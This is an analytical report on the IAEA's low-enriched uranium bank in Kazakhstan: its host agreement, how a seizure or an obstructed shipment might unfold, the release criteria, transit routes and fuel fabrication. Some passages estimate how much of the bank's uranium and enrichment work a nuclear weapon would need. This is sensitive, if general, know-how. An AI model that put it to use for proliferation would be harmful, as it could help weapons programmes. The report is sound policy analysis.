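This evidence is circumstantial. A notice would go through diplomatic channels and might not be made public. The topics Omirgazy lists for the cooperation plan, such as nuclear medicine and training, also do not include the bank. Still, a host that had just asked the IAEA to remove its uranium would probably not boast about storing it. Unless either party gave notice in private, the agreement will renew at the end of January 2027 and run until January 2037.

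The next deadline for giving notice would then be January 2036. The IAEA estimates that the donors' money will run out that same year, so the two sides will have to decide whether to continue the bank at about the same time as the IAEA has to find new money for it.

Before then, neither side can end the Kazakh agreement just because it has changed its mind. Russia and the IAEA can each leave the Angarsk agreement on a year's notice, but the Kazakh agreement has no such clause. The table lists the ways that agreement could end and who would pay to move the cylinders abroad.

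| How the agreement ends | What it takes | Who pays for the move abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | One side gives written notice at least a year before the ten-year term ends | The IAEA |
| Mutual consent | Both sides agree in writing | The IAEA |
| Serious breach by Kazakhstan | The IAEA gives a year's written notice | Kazakhstan |
| Serious breach by the IAEA | Kazakhstan gives a year's written notice | The IAEA |

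A government that in 2028 regretted hosting the bank would thus be bound for nearly nine more years, unless the IAEA agreed to leave or broke the agreement. It might be tempted to accuse the IAEA of a breach. The IAEA could dispute the accusation before arbitrators, but the year's notice could expire before the tribunal was complete. Each side appoints one arbitrator, and those two choose a third. If Kazakhstan failed to appoint anyone, the IAEA would have to wait six months before asking the President of the International Court of Justice to do it. The first two arbitrators would then have another six months to agree on a third before the President could step in again.

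The agreement does not suspend a termination during arbitration. The arbitration clause remains in force after termination for as long as people may bring claims for nuclear damage, which is up to thirty years for personal injury, so the IAEA could still win its case. But by then it might have spent months looking for somewhere else to put the uranium.

A year is a short time to find a new host, since finding the first one and agreeing terms took the IAEA four years. If the agreement ended before a new host was ready, the clauses needed to wind up the bank would remain in force, and both sides would have to cooperate to finish quickly. The agreement sets no date by which the last cylinder must leave. This protects the IAEA from eviction, but it also means a host that delayed the removal would not be breaking a deadline.

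If the IAEA began to distrust its host, it could probably also start shipping uranium out, at its own expense, while the agreement was still in force. Article I defines the bank as "up to" sixty cylinders, with no minimum, and its definition of operating the bank includes relocating it. Shipping the uranium out would be the IAEA's best defence against a government that was gradually turning hostile. The IAEA would need to act before the government decided to stop it, and it would need a place to send the cylinders.

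### A seizure, step by step

Suppose that one Friday in 2028 the Kazakh government decides to take all sixty cylinders.

Moving the uranium would be physically simple. A full cylinder weighs about 2.9 tonnes including the steel, so the whole stock weighs about 175 tonnes. Ulba's staff know how to move the cylinders and have the equipment. Twelve lorries carrying five cylinders each could remove everything, perhaps over a weekend. A government that only wanted to deny access to the uranium could leave it in place and tell the guards to turn IAEA staff away.

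How soon the IAEA noticed a seizure would depend on its equipment. If its cameras send images or even a regular signal to Vienna, it would know within hours that something was wrong. A dead camera would also be a warning, though the cause might be a power cut. If the equipment only records on site, the IAEA would not know until its staff next visited or somebody at the plant or in the government told it.

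Ordinary safeguards inspections would be slower still. For each kind of nuclear material, the IAEA sets itself a time limit for detecting the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. For LEU the limit is a year, because a thief would still have to enrich it, whereas the IAEA should be checking Iran's highly enriched uranium every month. The IAEA (2026) records that it reminded Iran of one of these limits in July 2025, after the bombing had ended inspections there.

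The cylinders, at least, are easy to count. A significant quantity of LEU contains 75 kg of U-235, and a full cylinder at 4.95% enrichment holds about 76 kg, so Kazakhstan could not take much without a whole cylinder going missing. Plant workers might try to replace a cylinder's contents with the same weight of unenriched UF6, but they would have to break any seal on the valve, and a laboratory test of a sample would reveal the switch.

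If the IAEA suspected something was wrong, the Director General would call the Kazakh government and send people to look. The agreement is strongest on access. Kazakhstan has promised to admit IAEA staff at any time, subject only to safety and security rules, so it could not keep them out for long and still claim to be honouring the agreement. An emergency might explain a delay of a few days, but it would be a poor explanation for a delay of several weeks.

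The IAEA could then pursue two kinds of complaint, because it both owns the uranium and inspects Kazakhstan's nuclear material. As owner, it could demand the uranium back, negotiate, and go to arbitration, where the tribunal's decision would be final. But the agreement sets no deadline for the negotiations or the decision, does not provide for emergency orders in the meantime, and gives nobody the power to enforce the result. Reactors typically refuel every one to two years, so a customer whose fuel was stuck in Oskemen would probably have to buy elsewhere or shut down before the tribunal ruled.

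The IAEA's inspection rights come from the safeguards agreement that Kazakhstan ratified by presidential decree (Republic of Kazakhstan, 1995) and from an additional protocol, in force since 2007, that gives inspectors wider access. If Kazakhstan hid the cylinders or kept inspectors out, it would break these agreements, and the IAEA's Board could then report it to the UN Security Council and suspend the agency's help to the country.

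Safeguards protect the bank well against secret appropriation but hardly at all against a government that openly withholds the uranium, because they do not forbid a country to have LEU. Suppose Kazakhstan announced that it was keeping the bank's uranium, reported every cylinder and invited the inspectors to count them. It would clearly have broken the Host State Agreement, yet the inspectors might find no uranium missing and no sign of a weapons programme. The same would be true if it admitted the inspectors but turned away the crew sent to collect a customer's cylinders.

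Referral to the Security Council does not bring uranium back. Iran is the best recent example of a state keeping the IAEA away from nuclear material, though it is a harsher case than Kazakhstan is ever likely to be, and the uranium there belongs to Iran. The IAEA's Board adopted a resolution in November 2025, five months after the strikes on Iran. In June 2026 the Director General was still reporting on the problem to the Board and the Security Council, in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). After a year of formal pressure, the inspectors were still shut out.

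The IAEA could make seized uranium hard to sell. It knows which cylinders it owns, so it could publish their details and warn fuel companies that anyone who accepted them would be handling stolen property. But this would not help a customer if Kazakhstan kept the cylinders in the store.

### What Kazakhstan would get out of it

Seizing the bank would not by itself give Kazakhstan the material for a bomb, because nobody can make one from uranium at 4.95% and the country has no plant to enrich it further. The amount is still large in weapons terms. The bank's 90 tonnes of uranium contain about 4.5 tonnes of U-235 (90 × 0.0495 = 4.455), or about 59 significant quantities of 75 kg each.

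Kazakhstan has invested in Russian enrichment plants instead of building its own. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium and Nuclear Power in Kazakhstan*, Kazatomprom agreed in 2006 to set up a joint venture with Tenex, a Russian state company, to expand a plant at Angarsk. In 2013 it acquired a stake in a larger plant at Novouralsk. These deals gave Kazakhstan a share in the business, but the centrifuges stayed in Russia, which would have no reason to enrich stolen IAEA uranium so that Kazakhstan could build a bomb.

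This restraint may not last. A strategy document that Interfax (2026) described in April provides for supplying uranium to future processing plants in Kazakhstan, including one for enrichment. It is only a plan, and a Kazakh plant would be under safeguards. But the bank would then be a different kind of temptation. A weapon needs about 28 kg of uranium at 90%, which contains the 25 kg of U-235 that the IAEA counts as a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium. Starting from the bank's uranium, and again leaving 0.3% U-235 in the waste:

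- one weapon would take about 540 kg of the bank's uranium, or roughly a third of a cylinder;
- the plant would need to do about 1,550 separative work units, compared with about 5,400 if it started from natural uranium.

An enrichment plant big enough to supply one large reactor does about 200,000 units of work a year, judging by the work needed to make the bank's stock. It could do 1,550 units in about three days, not counting the weeks or months that engineers might need to rearrange the centrifuges. If Kazakhstan built such a plant, the IAEA's one-year limit for detecting missing LEU would seem far too long, and the agency would have good reason to check the bank more often and perhaps to reconsider where it keeps the uranium.

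For now, anyone who seized the uranium in Kazakhstan could use it only as reactor fuel. Ulba makes fuel pellets, and its affiliate Ulba-TVS turns them into finished fuel assemblies, handling 200 tonnes of uranium a year, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Expands High-Tech Nuclear Fuel Manufacturing in East Kazakhstan*. At that rate, the bank's 90 tonnes would take about five and a half months to process. But Kazakhstan has no power reactor and hopes to start its first new one only in 2034. Its deal with the Russian builder already includes fuel for that reactor, as World Nuclear News' *Russia and Kazakhstan sign nuclear power plant agreement* reports. Any fuel made from the bank's uranium would have to go abroad, most likely to China, which already buys finished fuel from Kazakhstan. A Chinese power company would have to load its reactor with uranium that the IAEA was publicly trying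 to recover.

Kazakhstan would gain little by seizing the uranium. It mines around 40% of the world's supply, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakh Uranium for Asia* (2026). Producing the bank's stock took about 1,000 tonnes of natural uranium, which Kazakh mines produce in two weeks. Enrichment adds to the value, and prices have risen since the IAEA bought the uranium, so the stock may now be worth a few hundred million dollars. But Kazatomprom earns several billion dollars a year from customers who trust it to deliver what they have paid for, and no sensible government would risk that income to take the stock.

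Kazakhstan also has a diplomatic reputation to lose. It presents itself as the country that closed the Soviet nuclear test site at Semipalatinsk, and its delegation marked the anniversary of the closure at the IAEA in September 2026. In May President Tokayev offered to help with Iran's nuclear programme "solely out of goodwill", according to *Tokayev, IAEA Chief Deepen Nuclear Cooperation Amid Kazakhstan’s Atomic Energy Push* in The Astana Times. If Kazakhstan seized the IAEA's uranium, other countries would be unlikely to trust it with Iran's, which it has signalled it would take.

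### Which protections carry the weight

The main protection against seizure is probably that Kazakhstan has little use for the uranium. The immunity clauses make seizure plainly illegal, and the IAEA's seals and cameras make it hard to hide, which would worsen the diplomatic consequences. But a government that badly wanted the cylinders could take them anyway. The importance of Kazakhstan's lack of use for the uranium is an inference from its incentives, since no Kazakh government has tried to seize it, and the inference assumes the country still has no enrichment plant.

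None of that does much to stop the host from blocking a shipment. A government can do this without having any use for the uranium, most likely because of pressure from outside. Suppose Russia cut off a country's reactor fuel in a political quarrel, and the country turned to the bank. Russia is building Kazakhstan's first large nuclear power station, has agreed to lend Kazakhstan the money for it and will supply the fuel. It also controls one of the routes by which the cylinders could leave. Russia could ask Kazakhstan to delay the shipment with a safety review until the customer gave in.

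If Kazakhstan openly forbade a shipment, it would break a treaty and spoil the reputation that makes hosting the bank worthwhile. Delaying the shipment would do Kazakhstan much less harm, because few people outside the IAEA would be able to tell obstruction from caution. The agreement could have made delay riskier by setting a fixed deadline for approving shipments, or by providing for an arbitrator who could rule within weeks. Instead, it requires Kazakhstan to complete the procedures "as soon as possible", and if the two sides disagree about what was possible, the IAEA may need a year just to assemble a tribunal.

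## When uranium may be released, and who decides

The IAEA's Director General decides whether to release uranium from the bank, judging each request against five criteria that the Board of Governors approved in December 2010. A country that fails any of them cannot buy from the bank. Once the IAEA has decided to make a shipment, Kazakhstan can only delay it.

### The five criteria

The applicant has to be a member of the IAEA. Beyond that, the IAEA lists these criteria:

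- A nuclear power plant has suffered a disruption in its LEU supply "due to exceptional circumstances impacting availability and/or transfer".
- The state cannot get LEU from the commercial market, from another government or by any other such means.
- The latest Safeguards Implementation Report, the IAEA's yearly account of its inspections, concludes that the state has not diverted any declared nuclear material.
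- The Board is not considering any issue about how safeguards are working in that state.
- The state has a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, and safeguards under that agreement will apply to the bank's uranium.

The three safeguards criteria are largely matters of record, which an official could check quickly against the latest report, the Board's agenda and a list of agreements. The disruption and the lack of other sellers are harder to establish, because the Director General has to decide what counts as exceptional and how hard the applicant has tried to buy elsewhere.

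The list does not mention politics, although the bank's founders had political cut-offs in mind. The IAEA's 2009 draft limited the bank to disruptions "not related to technical or commercial considerations", which would have ruled out help after a fire at an enrichment plant. "Exceptional circumstances" could include such a fire, or a war that closed a railway. It is unclear whether the Board meant to go that far. When Yukiya Amano signed the Host State Agreement in 2015, he still spoke of an "unforeseen, non-commercial disruption", according to the IAEA's *Remarks at Signing of the Host State Agreement*. His speech does not bind later Directors General, but he was applying the criteria at the time.

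The IAEA restricted the Board paper containing the plan, but Lewis (2011) posted a copy online in *IAEA Fuel Bank* the month after the vote. He then posted the secretariat's January 2010 written replies to member states in *More IAEA Fuel Bank Docs*. Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan* reported that the secretariat described the bank in January 2010 as "designed to be used rarely".

### From application to shipment

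A hypothetical country has one 1,000-megawatt reactor and one foreign fuel supplier. During a dispute over fishing rights, the supplier's government revokes the export licence, and the reactor needs new fuel within a year.

The power company would ask the other enrichers for LEU, and its government would approach friendly governments. If they refused, the government would apply to the IAEA's Director General and could show the agency the refusals. An applicant to the Russian reserve at Angarsk has to name the power plants, specify the quantity and explain what has happened. Khlopkov reports in Yudin's volume that the IAEA reused Angarsk's eligibility criteria in planning its own bank, so an application to the bank would probably be similar.

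Khlopkov also writes that, for Angarsk, the Director General considers a claim of disruption if there is prima facie evidence for it, meaning evidence that is sufficient unless rebutted, and no clear information to the contrary. The country in the fishing quarrel could meet that standard of proof with a copy of the revoked licence.

The Director General keeps the Board informed throughout but does not ask it to vote. If the request meets the criteria, the country signs a supply agreement with the IAEA and pays. Ulba prepares the cylinders only after this, and they leave the site by train. The criteria set no deadline for the Director General's decision, although the applicant's reactor has a fixed date by which it must refuel.

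The criteria also do not rank applicants. If a large supplier cut off five countries with one reactor each, the bank could provide reloads for only three of them. The Director General would have to choose among the five or give each country less than it needed.

### What the buyer pays

The buyer must pay "the full cost to re-stock" the bank. Nuclear Engineering International described the price in 2010 as the prevailing market price. These amounts could differ, mainly because the market price may change before the IAEA buys replacement uranium, but also because restocking includes getting that uranium to Oskemen.

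The price risk could be large compared with the bank's budget. A reload of 30 tonnes takes about 213,000 separative work units to produce. If the price of enrichment rose by $20 a unit between the buyer's payment and the IAEA's purchase of replacement uranium, the replacement would cost $4.3 million more than expected. That is more than five years of the bank's running costs at the 2024 rate. The rule puts this risk on the buyer, but the buyer must pay before the uranium leaves, when the IAEA may not know the final replacement cost. The supply agreement would need a deposit or a later adjustment to cover the difference.

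Buyers must also pay before the IAEA ships the uranium. Rauf expected the bank's 90 tonnes to cost at least $130 million, which works out to at least $43 million for a 30-tonne reload. At Russia's early 2011 valuation of the Angarsk reserve, $300 million for about 81 tonnes, a reload would cost about $111 million. Both figures are old and give only a rough idea of the price. A small country whose power company was already in trouble might meet all five criteria and still be unable to pay.

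The IAEA would then have to restock from the same few enrichers that had refused to supply the buyer. It could do so if their governments objected only to that buyer. In a worldwide shortage it might have to wait, and the bank would have fewer cylinders for the next applicant in the meantime. Even in a normal market, the original stock did not arrive until the year after the IAEA agreed to buy it.

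### What the buyer promises

The supply agreement follows a model that the Board approved along with the bank. (Rauf dates the model to December 2009, but his notes cite the Board paper of November 2010.) The buyer may use the uranium only to make fuel for the power plant that lost its supply, and must keep it there unless the IAEA agrees to another location. Without the IAEA's agreement, it may not:

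- enrich the uranium further;
- transfer it to anyone else or re-export it;
- reprocess the spent fuel, which means chemically separating out the plutonium that forms in a reactor.

The IAEA cannot agree to the uranium being used in nuclear weapons or for any other military purpose, such as fueling a submarine reactor. The rules also apply to plutonium made from the bank's uranium, and to any nuclear material made from that plutonium. The buyer must meet the IAEA's safety standards and protect the uranium from theft and sabotage. It must also accept liability for nuclear accidents once the uranium leaves the bank, unless an international liability convention provides otherwise.

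If the buyer breaks these terms, Article XII of the IAEA's Statute allows the agency to demand the return of material it has supplied and the Board to report the country to the UN Security Council. The IAEA could recover unused uranium if the buyer cooperated, but fuel that had already spent a year in a reactor would be hard to take back.

Rauf considers these conditions stricter than any national export controls. Harvey, in *From Theory to Reality*, thinks the buyer commits only to "very basic" standards. Both can be right, because the conditions strictly limit what the buyer can do with the bank's uranium but put few limits on the rest of its nuclear programme. The buyer could build its own enrichment plant and run it on other uranium, as long as it followed its safeguards agreement.

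### Why the Board does not vote

A country is most likely to need the bank when it is in a dispute with its supplier, and the supplier's government probably sits on the Board. When the Board approved the bank in 2010, its members included China, France, Russia and the United States, as well as Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, the home countries of Urenco's owners. Between them, these governments could license or stop exports by every commercial enricher on Rauf's list.

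If each release needed the Board's approval, a supplier could try to have the release refused, or could delay it. Horner explains in *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan* that the Board usually meets four times a year and traditionally decides by consensus. It can hold a vote when consensus fails, but members are often reluctant to force one. The Board first considered the proposal for the bank in June 2009 and did not approve it until December 2010, which would have been too long for a reactor waiting for fuel.

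The Board dispensed with "case-by-case" authorisation for the bank and asked the Director General to keep it informed, as it had for the Angarsk reserve in 2009.

The IAEA's Statute puts the Director General under the authority of the Board, which appoints the Director General for a four-year term. Board members could presumably instruct the Director General not to release uranium, or change the criteria, but they would have to assemble a majority soon after hearing of the request. If the Board deadlocks, the Director General can still release the uranium, whereas a deadlock would block the release if each one required a Board vote.

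### How a supplier could still block a release

The ban on states with a safeguards issue before the Board gives suppliers another way to interfere. It applies while the Board is considering the issue, even if the Board has found no wrongdoing. In the fishing quarrel, the supplier's government could allege that its former customer had hidden a laboratory from inspectors. If it persuaded the Board to take up the allegation, the Director General would have to refuse the uranium until the Board had closed the matter.

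Harvey thinks the criteria are objective enough, because a majority of the Board's 35 members could reject a spurious accusation. But the applicant would then need a majority on a body that included its supplier and its supplier's allies, which is what the procedure was meant to avoid. The Board might also ask inspectors to investigate before it decided, and even an innocent country could run out of fuel while it waited.

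The accuser would face some obstacles. The IAEA's inspectors might contradict it, and a government that invented a violation would lose credibility. The Director General would also have to decide whether a complaint counted as an issue "under consideration". A hostile speech at a Board meeting probably would not, but a formal agenda item about the applicant's safeguards record probably would.

The criterion could exclude a state that had done nothing wrong. Since Russia's invasion in 2022, the Board has received regular reports on nuclear safety, security and safeguards in Ukraine, where Russian forces occupy the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. Under a literal reading of the criterion, Ukraine therefore has a safeguards issue before the Board. A sensible Director General would consider only the applicant's own conduct, but the text contains no such limit, and a Russian governor could point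 that out.

Suppliers might also have gained a veto through the uranium itself. Exporting countries often attach conditions to nuclear material, called "flags" in the industry, that continue to apply after a sale, including a right to approve any transfer to another country. Rauf reports that some supplier states wanted the IAEA to respect their flags when it released uranium from the bank. The secretariat refused, because a country that had cut off a customer could then have stopped the IAEA from supplying that customer.

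The model supply agreement still contains a clause that makes the uranium subject to the IAEA's obligations to the states that produced or processed it. According to Rauf, the secretariat took this in a 2012 internal note to mean obligations under the IAEA's Statute and the Board's criteria, not national export rules. Supplier governments might interpret the clause differently. Rauf was writing three years before the IAEA bought the uranium, so he could describe the agency's policy but not the terms France and Russia eventually accepted. Those terms would matter to a country that Russia had cut off, since Russia enriched nearly half the bank's stock.

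### Goldschmidt's objections

Goldschmidt (2009), a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, examined the agency's draft criteria in *Assurance of Nuclear Fuel Supply* a week before the Board first discussed them. The Board's 2010 plan addressed some of his objections but not others.

| Goldschmidt's objection to the 2009 draft | The rules since 2010 |
|---|---|
| The Director General cannot judge disputes over fuel contracts | The Director General still assesses the disruption, but the criteria do not require a ruling on the contract |
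| The Director General may be unable to confirm that nobody else will sell | Still part of the test |
| States without comprehensive safeguards could buy | Excluded |
| Only a "specific report" before the Board would disqualify a state | Any safeguards issue before the Board does |
| Nobody has to confirm that there is no sign of undeclared nuclear material | Still not required |
| The Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, is not required | Still not required |
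| Safety and security are not among the criteria | Still not criteria, but the supply agreement requires both |

The Board only partly addressed safety and security. A country must accept the IAEA's standards to sign the supply agreement and get uranium, but one with a weak nuclear regulator and poorly guarded sites could sign, promise to improve and receive the uranium. Goldschmidt wanted the Director General to consider safety and security when deciding which countries were eligible. The IAEA could reduce the problem by sending experts to the buyer's power plant before releasing the uranium, though the criteria do not require this.

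### A price dispute presented as a political cut-off

If a power company rejects a 30% price rise and its supplier stops deliveries, the company's government might tell the IAEA that the supplier is acting for political reasons. Goldschmidt argued that the IAEA does not know the commercial terms of fuel contracts and is not competent to rule on them. The contracts typically leave such disputes to three arbitrators, who can take months or even years to decide.

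He was right about the IAEA's competence, but the 2010 criteria don't require the Director General to decide who broke the contract. Price disputes are a normal part of business, so the Director General could reasonably find nothing exceptional about this one. The company could probably buy from another enricher. It would gain little from the bank, because it would have to pay the full cost of replacing the uranium.

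A case in which a state-owned supplier doubled its price for one customer a week after a diplomatic dispute would be harder to judge. The Director General could not be sure of the motive, but could find out whether anyone else would sell. There are few commercial enrichers, so the applicant could ask them all. But it could not prove that no trader or power company had LEU to spare, so the Director General would have to accept a reasonable search. The criteria also leave open whether a state is "unable" to buy LEU if one trader offers it at three times the usual price.

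In a doubtful case of this kind, the Director General should probably lean towards releasing the uranium, provided the safeguards criteria were met. A mistaken refusal could shut down a reactor, while a mistaken release would leave the bank short of some cylinders until the IAEA replaced them with the buyer's money.

### Iran, India and Pakistan

Iran has a comprehensive safeguards agreement but would fail other criteria. The Board is considering its safeguards record. On 2 July 2025, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency (IAEA, 2026). In September 2026 inspectors still had no access to Iran's declared nuclear material, according to Ajel News' *IAEA chief* (2026), so they can hardly conclude that Iran has not diverted any.

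If Russia stopped supplying fuel for Iran's power reactor at Bushehr, Iran could therefore not turn to the bank, even though its complaints about unreliable suppliers helped justify creating such a bank. The British-led Nuclear Fuel Assurance would not help Iran either, because its text, published by the IAEA, applies the same criteria to supplier governments' promises as to reserves.

India, Pakistan and Israel are outside the NPT and accept safeguards only on particular facilities and materials. Goldschmidt pointed out that they could have bought from the bank under the 2009 draft, which required only a safeguards agreement covering the uranium supplied. The Board instead required a buyer to have an agreement covering "all its peaceful nuclear activities", in the words of the paper that Horner quotes, so India could not buy fuel even for a reactor under constant inspection. One reason for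 such a rule is that a country can run its reactors on imported fuel and save its own uranium for weapons. Harvey counted another 17 states that were ineligible in 2011 because they had not yet brought a comprehensive safeguards agreement into force.

India nevertheless voted for the bank, saying it wanted to take part in such schemes as a supplier. An American official told Horner that India would probably not have been a customer anyway, because the bank was too small for its needs and was aimed at countries "just starting out". The requirement also seems to exclude the five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognises, which do not have comprehensive safeguards agreements either.

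### A state that refuses the Additional Protocol

A country can buy from the bank without accepting the Additional Protocol. Without the protocol, inspectors mostly check the material and sites that the country has declared, and are less likely to find anything it has hidden.

Goldschmidt thought the bank should require it. He gave the example of a state in which inspectors discover undeclared material and place it under safeguards. The IAEA could then report that the state had not diverted any declared material, even if it still did not know why the state had hidden the material or whether there was more. The 2010 criteria would exclude this state if the Board was considering the problem, but would not clearly exclude it if the Board had not taken up the inspectors' doubts.

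The bank's uranium could be useful to a country with a hidden enrichment plant. A 30-tonne reload would be enough starting material for about 55 weapons, at 540 kg each, and most of the enrichment work would already be done. The country would have to divert the uranium without inspectors noticing and, if the uranium had already been made into fuel, convert it back to UF6. Safeguards on the reload should reveal a large diversion, but without the protocol, inspectors would be less likely to know about the hidden plant beforehand.

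Harvey defends leaving the protocol out because the bank exists to make countries comfortable buying their fuel, and a stricter rule would turn away some that might otherwise build enrichment plants. Such a rule would also have been hard to get through the Board, where 14 of the 35 members belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement and many developing countries suspected such schemes of limiting their rights. Britain dropped the protocol from its own scheme. Harvey thought this was probably because the protocol is voluntary, countries such as Egypt did not want to be pressed into it, and neither fuel reserve had required it.

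His argument is stronger for the bank than it would be for a scheme that supplied enrichment technology, because the bank's uranium is under safeguards and the buyer has to replace what it takes. Goldschmidt's more modest proposal would have addressed much of the concern without requiring any state to join the protocol. He suggested that the secretariat also have to confirm that it had found nothing that, in its own judgement, raised a possible proliferation concern. That would have let the Director General refuse a suspicious applicant before the Board considered its case, but it would also have given the IAEA's staff more discretion, and some developing countries already distrusted the scheme.

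## Getting released uranium to a reactor

Once the Director General has approved a request and the buyer has paid, the buyer has a claim on about twenty steel cylinders of uranium in eastern Kazakhstan, but it needs finished fuel at its own power plant. The cylinders have to cross at least one other country, and a factory has to turn the uranium into fuel of the right shape for the buyer's reactor. The IAEA has arranged much of the transport but none of the fuel fabrication.

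Nobody has tried any of this with a real customer. The Ulba plant says no country has asked for uranium since the bank began operating in December 2019 (The Astana Times, *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*).

### Leaving Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan must not obstruct the IAEA's cargo, but Article VI of the Host State Agreement requires the agency to send it a list of the goods at least 90 days before any import or export, with an exact description and a six-digit customs code for each item. At least 30 days before the shipment, the agency must also say how the cargo will travel and where it will cross the border. The article makes no exception for emergencies, although Kazakhstan could presumably accept shorter notice.

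The same article exempts the cargo from customs duties and export bans, so it could leave even if Kazakhstan had stopped all other uranium exports. The IAEA may also use the Kazakh railways at the lowest rate that state bodies pay.

The 90-day requirement need not delay a delivery by 90 days. In the French text that the IAEA published, the list covers goods the agency "expects" to export and does not have to name the buyer. The agency could send the list on the day it received a credible application, then use the three months to check the criteria, sign the supply agreement and collect payment. The 30-day notice is less flexible because the agency must know the route by then. If Russia refused the train a week before departure, the IAEA would have to name a new border crossing and, on a strict reading, wait another 30 days.

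### The route through Russia

Kazakhstan's only coast is on the Caspian Sea, which has no natural outlet to the ocean. Unless the uranium is going to a neighbour, another country has to let it through, and for nuclear cargo that can take a treaty. The University of Oregon's *Agreement between the government of the Russian Federation* (2010) reproduces a treaty that Russia, Slovakia and Ukraine concluded so that nuclear material could travel between Russia and Slovakia across Ukraine. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 closed that route, and days later a Russian cargo plane flew fuel to Slovakia under an exemption from the European ban on Russian aircraft.

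In June 2015, the IAEA's Board approved a transit agreement with Russia along with its agreement with Kazakhstan. The IAEA and Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, signed the transit agreement that month at an economic forum in St Petersburg. It covers uranium and equipment travelling to and from the bank. According to *Agreement between the Government of the Russian Federation*, an entry in the legal database of the FAO, the UN's food agency, the agreement has no end date, requires Russia to ensure safe transit, and makes Rosatom responsible for carrying it out.

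The IAEA must also tell Russia immediately if the agreement with Kazakhstan ends or is suspended, which suggests that Russia's duties depend on that agreement. If so, the agency could lose its right of transit just when it needed to move all sixty cylinders to a new host.

In September 2018 the IAEA signed a commercial contract with Tenex, a Rosatom company, to provide all the logistics for transport across Russia, as World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Russia agree on transit for LEU Bank* reported. KTZ Express, a Kazakh company, does the same job in Kazakhstan.

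The 2019 shipment from France is the best guide to what a delivery would involve, because a customer's uranium could follow the same route in reverse. According to IAEA's *The Journeys of the Two Shipments of Low-Enriched Uranium* (2020), workers at Orano's plant put each cylinder inside a steel protective package, and eight lorries carried them to the port, four on each. The cylinders went by sea to Russia, and a cargo train then took them the last 4,000 km to Oskemen in about a week.

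The whole journey was 7,400 km and took more than four weeks, so most of the time must have been spent at sea and in ports. Marta Ferrari, who ran the project, told Nuclear Engineering International that the journey had given the IAEA confidence in using the route for a customer. That was in October 2019, more than two years before Russia invaded Ukraine.

The war has not closed the route for Kazakh uranium through St Petersburg. Kazatomprom shipped its exports that way in the third quarter of 2022 without transport or insurance problems, according to World Nuclear News' *Kazatomprom looking to increase quota for trans-Caspian uranium route*, and in March 2026 the company still described the route as fully operational. Uzbekistan has also used it, under a contract to send 500 containers of uranium concentrate to France, according to Fergana's *Kazakhstan to Transport Uzbek Uranium to France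 via Russia*.

Sanctions have affected Russian uranium more than uranium that only passes through Russia. A 2024 US law bans imports of enriched uranium made in Russia, with waivers available only until the end of 2027. A Russian plant enriched the uranium in 28 of the bank's cylinders, so an American fuel factory could not normally accept them. The IAEA could instead send some of its 32 French cylinders, as a reload takes about 20.

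None of this shows that Russia would let a shipment through to a country it was trying to punish. Rosatom would be both the supplier that had stopped the fuel and the company responsible for moving its replacement. Like Kazakhstan, Russia could delay a shipment without openly breaking its treaty, for example by reporting a shortage of suitable wagons.

### China and the Caspian Sea

The IAEA could also ship the uranium through China. On 5 April 2017 it signed an agreement under which China will ensure safe transit to and from the bank, according to World Nuclear News' *Chinese transit assured for LEU Bank* (2017). Jawerth reports that the agency also has a contract with a Chinese transport company. Neither of the 2019 shipments went that way, so the IAEA has less experience with the route. It may be shorter for a customer in Asia. Uranium for a customer in Europe would have to cross China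 by rail and then sail around much of the world, taking perhaps two to three months in all. If Russia refused transit, that would still be better than waiting for it to agree.

Another route avoids both countries. Trains carry the uranium to Kazakhstan's Caspian coast, ships take it to Azerbaijan, and trains take it on to a Georgian port on the Black Sea. Kazatomprom began shipping uranium this way in 2018, when St Petersburg's port stopped accepting nuclear cargo because the city was hosting World Cup football matches (World Nuclear News, *Kazatomprom completes trans-Caspian uranium delivery*). The route carried 48% of the company's deliveries to Western customers in 2025, up from 26% in 2024, according to The Times of Central Asia.

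The bank probably could not use the Caspian route at short notice. Kazatomprom ships natural uranium this way, which cannot start a chain reaction in ordinary transport conditions. The bank's uranium, enriched to 4.95%, could in principle start one if enough of it came together with water, so countries along the route have to approve the packaging specifically for enriched material. The IAEA's accounts of the bank list transit agreements only with Russia and China, and nobody appears to have sent enriched UF6 across the Caspian.

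Delays have occurred even with the simpler cargo. Interfax's *Kazatomprom, Inkai ship uranium to Canada via Trans-Caspian route* reported that in October 2022 part of a consignment for Canada was waiting at the Georgian port of Poti for the rest to arrive. Azerbaijan was also holding up a shipment that autumn. At the time, Kazatomprom's agreements with the transit countries allowed 3,500 tonnes of uranium, according to S&P Global. Thirty tonnes for the bank would add little to that, so the obstacle is permission rather than capacity.

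The IAEA could remove the problem by negotiating with Azerbaijan and Georgia now and sending a trial cargo of one or two cylinders. Kazakhstan's parliament has approved common rules for moving radioactive material within the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. The rules should make it easier for members to recognise each other's permits (Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan Ratifies CIS Regulations on Radioactive Material Transport*). Georgia left the group in 2009, so it would need separate arrangements.

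A swap could at least delay the need to move the uranium. S&P Global reported that Kazatomprom keeps stocks at Western plants and can trade uranium there for uranium in Kazakhstan. The IAEA might ask a European fuel factory to start work with LEU it already held, then replace that LEU when the bank's cylinders arrived. But the factory's stock usually belongs to other power companies, which would have to agree, and their governments might object for the same reasons they had refused to sell to the customer.

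### From UF6 to a fuel assembly

Reactors cannot burn UF6. Their fuel is a solid ceramic, uranium dioxide, sealed in metal tubes. A fuel factory makes it in several stages:

1. Workers heat a cylinder until the UF6 turns to gas, then react the gas with steam and hydrogen. The overall reaction, UF6 + 2H2O + H2 → UO2 + 6HF, produces uranium dioxide powder and hydrogen fluoride. This is conversion.
2. They blend the uranium down to the enrichment that the reactor needs.
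3. Presses shape the powder into pellets about a centimetre long, and furnaces at around 1,700°C harden them.
4. Machines load the pellets into thin tubes of zirconium alloy, fill the tubes with helium and weld them shut.
5. Workers fix a few hundred of these rods into a frame. The result is a fuel assembly, which a crane lowers into the reactor.

A 30-tonne reload comes to about six million pellets, at five or six grams of uranium dioxide each.

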